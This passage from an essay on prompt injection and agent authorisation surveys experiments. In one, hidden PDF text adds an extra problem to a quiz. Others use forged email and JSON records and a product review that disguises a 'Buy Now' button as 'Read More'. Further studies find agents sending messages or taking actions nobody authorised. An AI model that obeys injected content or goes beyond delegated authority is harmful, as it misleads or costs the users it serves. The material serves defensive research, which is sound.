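- The instructions behind it come from an authorised source, with an exception for outside instructions that serve the task.
- Information goes only to people who may have it.

An example from Siu and colleagues shows how hard these conditions are to apply. A user asks an agent to order the ingredients for dinner, and the recipe page contains an instruction to pay with a particular card. Paying serves the task, but they count this as a violation because only the user should choose the card.

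Their own formula would allow it. The exception for recipes permits an instruction from a stranger whenever the action serves the task. The formula separately requires every action to serve the task, so the condition on sources never blocks anything by itself. Whether an action is allowed then depends on how much the user's request covers, and "order the ingredients" does not specify who chooses the card.

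A small experiment from November 2026 with a school algebra quiz raises the same difficulty. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) describes giving Claude and Codex the quiz as a PDF and asking for a complete worked answer sheet. The printed page had five problems and an optional challenge. In one version, the file also contained text invisible to readers, including a sixth problem, t² − 11t + 24 = 0, and requests for any AI to identify itself, deal with a cryptographic signature and repeat a phrase from *The Shining*.

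Both assistants solved the sixth problem correctly, giving 3 and 8, and carried out none of the other hidden requests. Claude noted that the problem was not on the printed page and said it had included the problem for completeness. Codex solved it despite writing that it treated embedded notes to AI as document content, not instructions. Howard recorded one run per assistant for each version, so the experiment does not establish a failure rate.

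The extra algebra did no harm, and the assistants were arguably being thorough. But "solve this equation" is an instruction, and the user had asked them to follow instructions of that kind, so an assistant that ignored every instruction in the file would have returned a blank answer sheet. Claude and Codex rejected the requests that clearly did not belong in a quiz, but they could not tell from the text whether the teacher had set the sixth problem. Comparing the file with the printed page would have settled that here, but not if the added question had been visible.

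Training a model to ignore injected instructions does not necessarily teach it to recognise what the user has authorised. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) gave two models emails that invited an automatic reply. The developer's instructions allowed replies that the user had authorised, but the user had asked only for a summary. An ordinary Llama model replied in 50% to 54% of cases. Meta SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist injection, replied in 85% to 88% and was worse at recognising that the user had not authorised a reply.

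### Delegated authority

A user can remove some of this uncertainty by stating in advance what each sender may ask for. For example, someone might let a travel agency move an existing booking by up to two days, change a seat, or add a luggage allowance for less than $50. The agent would follow the agency's emails on those matters and refer everything else to the user.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) contrasts this explicit delegation with implicit delegation, in which an agent infers its authority from a general instruction or from what it is able to do. Explicit delegation leaves a record, such as a policy that software can check. The paper recommends that the record also set limits on resources, operations, time and purpose.

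Telling a model which kind of action a sender may request does not reliably stop it from carrying out other kinds. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 scenarios in which a user gave a sender authority over one kind of action and the sender then requested a different kind. Three leading models each carried out 30% to 36% of these requests. When the models had first seen the sender make some legitimate requests, the rate fell to 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 24% for Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4.

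An agent can also treat permission for one request as permission for another in the same message. In 100 further scenarios, a colleague asked the agent both to do something it was allowed to do, such as create a ticket, and to send something to an outside contact without approval. GPT-5.2 sent it in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. Nobody was trying to trick the models. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12% and the other two models' rates fell to zero.

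Checks outside the model work much better, at least when the user's request is specific. Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, tested browser agents on simulated websites where the user was already signed in. In one scenario, an attacker's two-sentence note on a page led the agent to approve another company's access to the user's account. In the other, the note led the agent to register a web address that would receive the account's billing notices. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in all 73 runs.

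Hossen first added an instruction that only the user's task could authorise such actions. With Claude Haiku 4.5, seven of ten attacks on the approval page still succeeded. He then had the website check each request against a list of what the user's task allowed, fixed before the agent started. The agents still sent the unauthorised request in all 70 runs, but the website rejected every one. It accepted the request in every run where the user had named the action.

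The test with billing notices also shows the limit of this approach. The user had asked the agent to complete any pending setup tasks in a guide but had not mentioned a web address, so the list of permitted addresses was empty. The empty list blocked the attacker's address, but it would also have blocked the right address in a genuine guide. Hossen did not test that case, because in the authorised runs the user supplied the address.

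Many everyday requests are at least as vague. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that "Handle my travel" sets no spending limit and does not specify which airports are acceptable or who may see identity documents. Someone has to fill in those details before software can enforce them. OpenAI warns users of its browser agent against vague requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed".

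Delegated authority therefore rebuts much of the claim that some tasks require an agent to obey its input. The agent can safely obey requests that someone has listed in advance, within fixed limits. The user must either handle other requests personally or let the agent judge them and risk a wrong judgment.

The list also does not show whether a permitted request is accurate or honest. The travel agency may be mistaken about a cancelled flight, or someone may have taken over its email account.

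### Attacks that contain only data

An agent that perfectly separated instructions from data could still be misled by false data. *Attacks by Content* (2025) gives the example of an agent that is looking for airline tickets and reads that they are 10% cheaper on a certain site. If the claim is false, the agent may send money to a fraudster who never gave it an instruction.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, by Choi, Kim and colleagues, takes the trick behind the fake maintainer's comment on GitHub and tests it in other kinds of data. An agent receives an email as a record with separate fields. The email service fills in the sender's address, and the sender writes the body. If part of the body imitates a second record, a model may mistake the one email for two, though an ordinary program would not.

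An inexact imitation can also work. When the researchers replaced the proper punctuation with various substitutes, GPT-5.2 still accepted the false record in 36% to 43% of tests on JSON, a common format for structured data.

The same trick can change what an agent clicks. The researchers put text in a product review that looked to the model like a "Read More" button but had the ID of the page's real "Buy Now" button. Agents summarising the reviews clicked "Buy Now" as a result. Claude in Chrome asked for confirmation first, but its message did not show which button it was about to click. ChatGPT Atlas resisted the attack because it gave buttons random IDs that the attacker could not predict.

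In their main experiment, Choi and colleagues tested an agent running on GPT-5.2 on 96 user tasks from AgentDojo, the benchmark of office tasks. They wrote 108 data attacks and compared them with the benchmark's 935 instruction attacks. With no added defence, instruction attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time and data attacks 49.1%. The table shows how well three defences protected against the data attacks, and the drawbacks of each.

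| Defence | Data attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Random codes added to field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent's rules for tool calls | 22.2% | 81.4% |
| Strictest version of CaMeL | 0% | 36.5% |

A classifier trained to spot injections missed all 108 data attacks. Another model, which checked whether the agent's actions fitted the user's request, flagged 14 but identified the false data as the cause in only one. Both defences are designed to detect an outside instruction or an agent that has abandoned its task, but in these attacks the agent was still doing what the user had asked, using information the attacker had supplied.

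The gap between 0.2% and 49.1% probably exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of attack. The instruction attacks were old ones from a public benchmark, while the researchers designed the data attacks for this experiment. An attacker who adapted the instructions to GPT-5.2 would probably have succeeded more often.

Besides making a false claim, these attacks forge information that is supposed to come from the email service or website. Software could prevent many of them by keeping that information where a sender's text cannot imitate it. The random codes did this in part, and failed mainly when the attacker added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra payment in a list of transactions. The experiment therefore shows that separating instructions from data is not enough, but it does not show that better-designed records would also fail.

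A person who lies under their own name leaves no forgery to detect. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian discuss an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Suppose the agent cannot check this, and a genuine email and a dishonest one would look exactly the same. If the agent pays with probability a, then

chance of paying the dishonest request + chance of refusing the genuine one = a + (1 − a) = 1

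Making the agent more cautious reduces the number of false refunds it pays but increases the number of genuine ones it refuses. Greater intelligence does not help, because the agent has the same information whether a request is genuine or false. To tell them apart, it needs another source of information, such as the department head or a record of approvals.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that their proof does not show how often an agent will face two cases it cannot tell apart. That depends on what the agent can check. If a company recorded every approval in one system, the agent could look up whether this refund was approved, and the dilemma would disappear. They expect such ambiguity to become more common as agents work with less supervision.

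Confirming who sent a message is a weaker check than confirming what it claims. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that authentication shows where something came from, not whether it is safe or correct. For example, a genuine supplier can send an inflated invoice.

### How far the comparison with people goes

Companies received forged invoices long before they had AI agents, and they kept accepting invoices. They match each invoice to an order, call the supplier on a known number, and require a second signature for large payments. If these checks make the risk tolerable for a human accountant, they might do the same for an agent.

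OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) takes this view. It says detecting a well-developed injection is the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It compares an agent to a customer service worker. Some customers will inevitably mislead the worker, so the employer limits refunds. OpenAI recommends asking what controls would apply to a person in a similar job and applying the same ones to the agent.

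This is a good reply to the claim that false data makes agents unusable. Ordinary software can match every invoice to an order. But an agent differs from an accountant in ways that make some human safeguards less effective.

People are good at noticing when a request does not belong. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, by Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, gives the example of a drive-through customer who orders a cheeseburger and then asks for the contents of the cash drawer. No worker would hand over the money. According to the Berkman Klein Center's summary of the essay (2026), Schneier and Raghavan think language models lack an "interruption reflex", the habit of stopping when something seems wrong. Newer models resist many requests as crude as the one at the drive-through, but the forged records fooled GPT-5.2 about half the time. A person looking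 at the same inbox would usually see one email with some strange text in it.

Fraudsters can also practise on their own copy of an agent, which they cannot do with an accountant. OpenAI describes an email reported in 2025 that posed as a follow-up about company restructuring and asked for an employee's details. It worked on ChatGPT 50% of the time in tests with one particular user request. Accountants differ, and one who spots a fraud can warn the rest, so the same message is less likely to fool accountants at thousands of companies.

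A second signature also helps only if the approval request shows something besides the agent's own summary, such as the original order or the supplier's bank details already on file. ChatGPT's Safe Url feature takes a similar approach to data leaks. When it detects that the agent is about to send information from the conversation to an outside site, it blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation.

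Some of these disadvantages may shrink. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist manipulation better than a person, though using one may not always be feasible or affordable. Even that model would have to ask someone or check a record to find out whether the department head had approved the refund.
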